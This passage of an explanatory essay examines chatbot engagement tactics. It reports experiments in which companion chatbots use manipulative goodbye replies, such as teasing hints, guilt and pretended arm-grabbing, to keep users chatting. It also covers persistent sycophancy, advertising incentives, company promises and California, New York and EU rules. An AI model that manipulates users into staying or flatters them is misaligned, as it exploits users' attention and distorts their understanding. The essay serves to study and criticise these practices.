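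The researchers then had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot answered each goodbye with one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
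|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people chatting longest, and it was no more likely than a neutral goodbye to make them want to quit. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity but left enjoyment about the same. A company that tracked both engagement and complaints would probably drop the begging and grabbing but keep the hint.

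The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after one of the manipulative replies. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of people replied politely. An engagement metric would have counted all those messages as use of the product.

The harm here is small, since people lost only about 80 seconds because of the hint. The researchers did not test whether anyone came away with a false belief. Some evidence also suggests that companion chatbots are not especially habit-forming. Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either a companion chatbot or word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey said they had used the chatbot again. Of the 65 word-game players who answered, 62% said they had played again. The result is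 reassuring, but less so for lonely people who seek out a companion chatbot, because the participants used one at the researchers' request.

### Blunt or polite correction

A chatbot can correct someone without being harsh. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine they were about to do something against advice, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. The chatbot then objected in one of three styles. In the blunt style, it told them what not to do and what to do instead. In the polite style, it suggested an alternative and left the choice open. In the third, it seemed to let its disapproval slip out, then corrected itself.

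| Style | Anger (1–7) | Persuasiveness (1–7) | Said they would change their plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2.45 | 2.62 | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 3.44 | 33% |
| Slip and self-correction | 2.39 | 3.00 | 22% |

One person who got the blunt version wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing it was right. Polite correction was more persuasive, but some people found it bland and said they would forget it. The slips surprised people more than the polite replies did. Some people found the slips funny and human, while others felt shamed. The three styles did about equally well at making people stop and think.

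The plans were imaginary, and it is easier for people to say they would change than to do it. The published examples also suggest that the polite chatbot gave reasons more often, such as better health or lower emissions, and these may have persuaded people as much as its politeness did. Even so, the polite version annoyed people least, although it disagreed with every user's plan. A chatbot could tell the woman with the coffee plan just as politely that she has no evidence her subscribers will stay.

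### Break reminders

In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. It is unclear whether such reminders help, and none of the experiments described above tested them.

The interviews suggest that timed reminders would have a modest effect. In their diaries, participants described sessions lasting from fifteen minutes to four hours, and some kept the chatbot open while cooking or working. A timer would not distinguish an evening of occasional questions from an evening of anxious typing. Several participants also knew they were relying on the chatbot too much but continued because they had nowhere better to go. They would learn nothing new from a reminder, though it may help someone who has lost track of time.

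Vecchione and colleagues suggest letting users set their own stopping points and having the chatbot wind down when a conversation becomes long or repetitive. They have not tested these ideas, but a company could do so by showing reminders to stop in a random half of long sessions and asking people the next day whether they were glad they had stayed. Shorter sessions alone would not show that the reminders succeeded, because some of the conversations they cut short may have been useful.

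### Letting users ask for challenge

Many of the people interviewed had tried to stop the flattery themselves by writing standing instructions against "glazing", their word for excessive praise. One wished that the chatbot "would fight with me a little bit more". They said that keeping the flattery out took continual work because the chatbot tended to drift back to agreeing. This work is hardest when a person is upset, which is when they may most need a second opinion.

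A setting could spare users that work, but it has to do more than add a sentence to the system prompt. Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts on two models, including one that explicitly warned against sycophancy. Even the best prompt left GPT-4o mini sycophantic on 89% of test questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 77%. Both models are small and, by late 2026, old, so people using the setting would want evidence that it works on their own model.

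The default also matters, because many people never open a settings menu. Since tastes differ, an app could ask new users what kind of response they want and let them choose separately for different topics. Someone could then ask for blunt criticism of a business plan and sympathy about a divorce. They could also decide while calm how the chatbot should respond when they are upset, and still change that choice later.

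### Who should decide

A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable than users' ratings favour can be accused of paternalism. Adults are entitled to comfort. They can ask a friend to take their side without wanting a fair hearing for the other party, or let someone else make a decision because they are tired. A company has no obvious authority to tell them they should have wanted to learn something instead. The interviews strengthen this objection because some participants had little other support, and a sterner chatbot could leave them with less.

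A choice made under a false impression doesn't show what the person wants. A shopper may rate an assistant highly after it falsely promises her a phone with 5G, but she still wants 5G, and deferring to her rating would ignore that. Vecchione and colleagues add that when the alternatives are a waiting list or a $200 bill, people may keep using a chatbot without accepting how it behaves.

Defenders of user choice can reply that everyone chooses with some false beliefs. If a false belief were enough reason to disregard a choice, a company could overrule almost any decision by claiming to know better. The remedy for a false impression is to correct it and let the person choose again. Poor access to therapy is a reason to provide more therapy, but it doesn't show that people would be better off if the chatbot they rely on became less comforting.

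That reply is a strong objection to a chatbot that withholds comfort, but a much weaker defence of one that misleads, because stopping a chatbot from creating a false impression takes no choice away from the user. Treating ratings as votes also raises a difficulty. A woman who gives a thumbs up to flattery has a right to choose comfort in her own conversation, but that right does not cover other users, including those who prefer criticism, and training on her rating changes the chatbot for them too.

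The two positions overlap. Supporters of either can accept a chatbot that encourages the woman with the coffee plan when she asks for encouragement, and they should all object if it tells her that she needs no food licence when she does. They differ over cases in between, such as when she asks for encouragement and the chatbot detects a serious flaw in the plan. One reasonable policy is to mention the flaw briefly and then give her the encouragement she asked for. She loses very little if she already knew about it, and if she didn't, she can now decide whether she still wants only encouragement.

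### How chatbots make money

The way a company earns money affects which kind of engagement it wants. A company that sells subscriptions earns more when users renew, and advertising also lets it earn more when they spend longer with the product. Suppose each reply costs half a cent to produce. If a subscriber who pays $20 a month sends 100 extra messages, the company loses 50 cents unless those messages make her more likely to renew. If the company instead shows her advertising worth one cent per message, it earns 50 cents from the same 100 messages after costs.

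Advertising is spreading in chatbots. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* reports that Perplexity began experimenting with ads in 2024, and Microsoft's Copilot followed a few months later. Google's AI search and Amazon's shopping chatbot show ads too. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon test them in the free version of ChatGPT, although its chief executive had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling". Advertising adds a second risk to users' understanding, because a company could earn more by letting advertisers influence the answers.

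Among the companion apps, the source of income did not determine behaviour. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, and Replika and Character.ai did not. On average, the apps with ads used emotional pressure after 43% of goodbyes, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.ai. But Chai, which had ads, had the lowest rate of the five. A sixth app, Flourish, never applied pressure. It had neither ads nor paid extras and is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose. Six apps are far too few to separate the effect of advertising from that of their other differences.

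Competition can help users, but mainly with things they can see. Several people in the interviews chose Claude over ChatGPT because they preferred Anthropic's stated privacy protections. Users can also leave a chatbot that feels cold or pushy, but they are much less likely to leave over an answer they like and don't realize is wrong.

Emotional attachment also makes it harder for users to punish a company by switching to a competitor. One participant had spent months building a romantic companion in ChatGPT. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, he tried to recreate her on another platform and called the result "a xerox of a Xerox".

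### What companies promise and what outsiders can check

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said it did not aim to hold people's attention and cared more about whether they left having done what they came for. It also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Within a few months, the company set a target for increasing daily users in its "Code Orange" memo. These aims don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can seek more users without keeping each of them longer.

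OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, honesty and care. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 addresses engagement more directly, stating that Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them. The constitution allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for a piece of code but doesn't want to learn programming.

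Outsiders can check some of the resulting behaviour. The test of teasers also counted how often models offered to do extra work at the end of an answer, again without a system prompt. Three Claude models did so in 16–18% of answers, close to the 19% for GPT-5.3 Chat, OpenAI's main chat model. Two Gemini models did so in about 6–7%, and two smaller GPT-5.4 models in 57% and 71%. The samples were small, with only 33 answers from Claude Opus 4.6, and an offer of help is often welcome. Outsiders can also compare models using *DarkBench* (2025), a set of tests for manipulative chatbot behaviour that includes a category for attempts to retain users.

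The companies' reasons for these behaviours are much harder to check. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a model with fewer caveats and "dead ends", and said that the changes reflected user feedback. Anyone can count the caveats before and after, but only OpenAI can say which feedback it used, how much weight it gave to return visits, and whether the missing caveats were needless or were warnings that people disliked. A company could let outsiders check such claims by publishing the measures that decide its live tests and disclosing any version it rejected even though people used it more.

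### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. A company must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. An early draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and similar features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed this restriction.

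New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It requires reminders to all users, including adults, that the companion is not human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. The longest sessions in the interview study lasted about four hours, so the law would have required only one reminder after the opening notice, even in those sessions.

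Neither state's law, as enacted, regulates how a chatbot may answer a goodbye or prevents a company from training on time spent or messages sent. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A hint that keeps someone for 80 seconds would probably not meet that standard, but a chatbot that repeatedly kept a distressed person from leaving might, if someone could show that the conversations had harmed that person.
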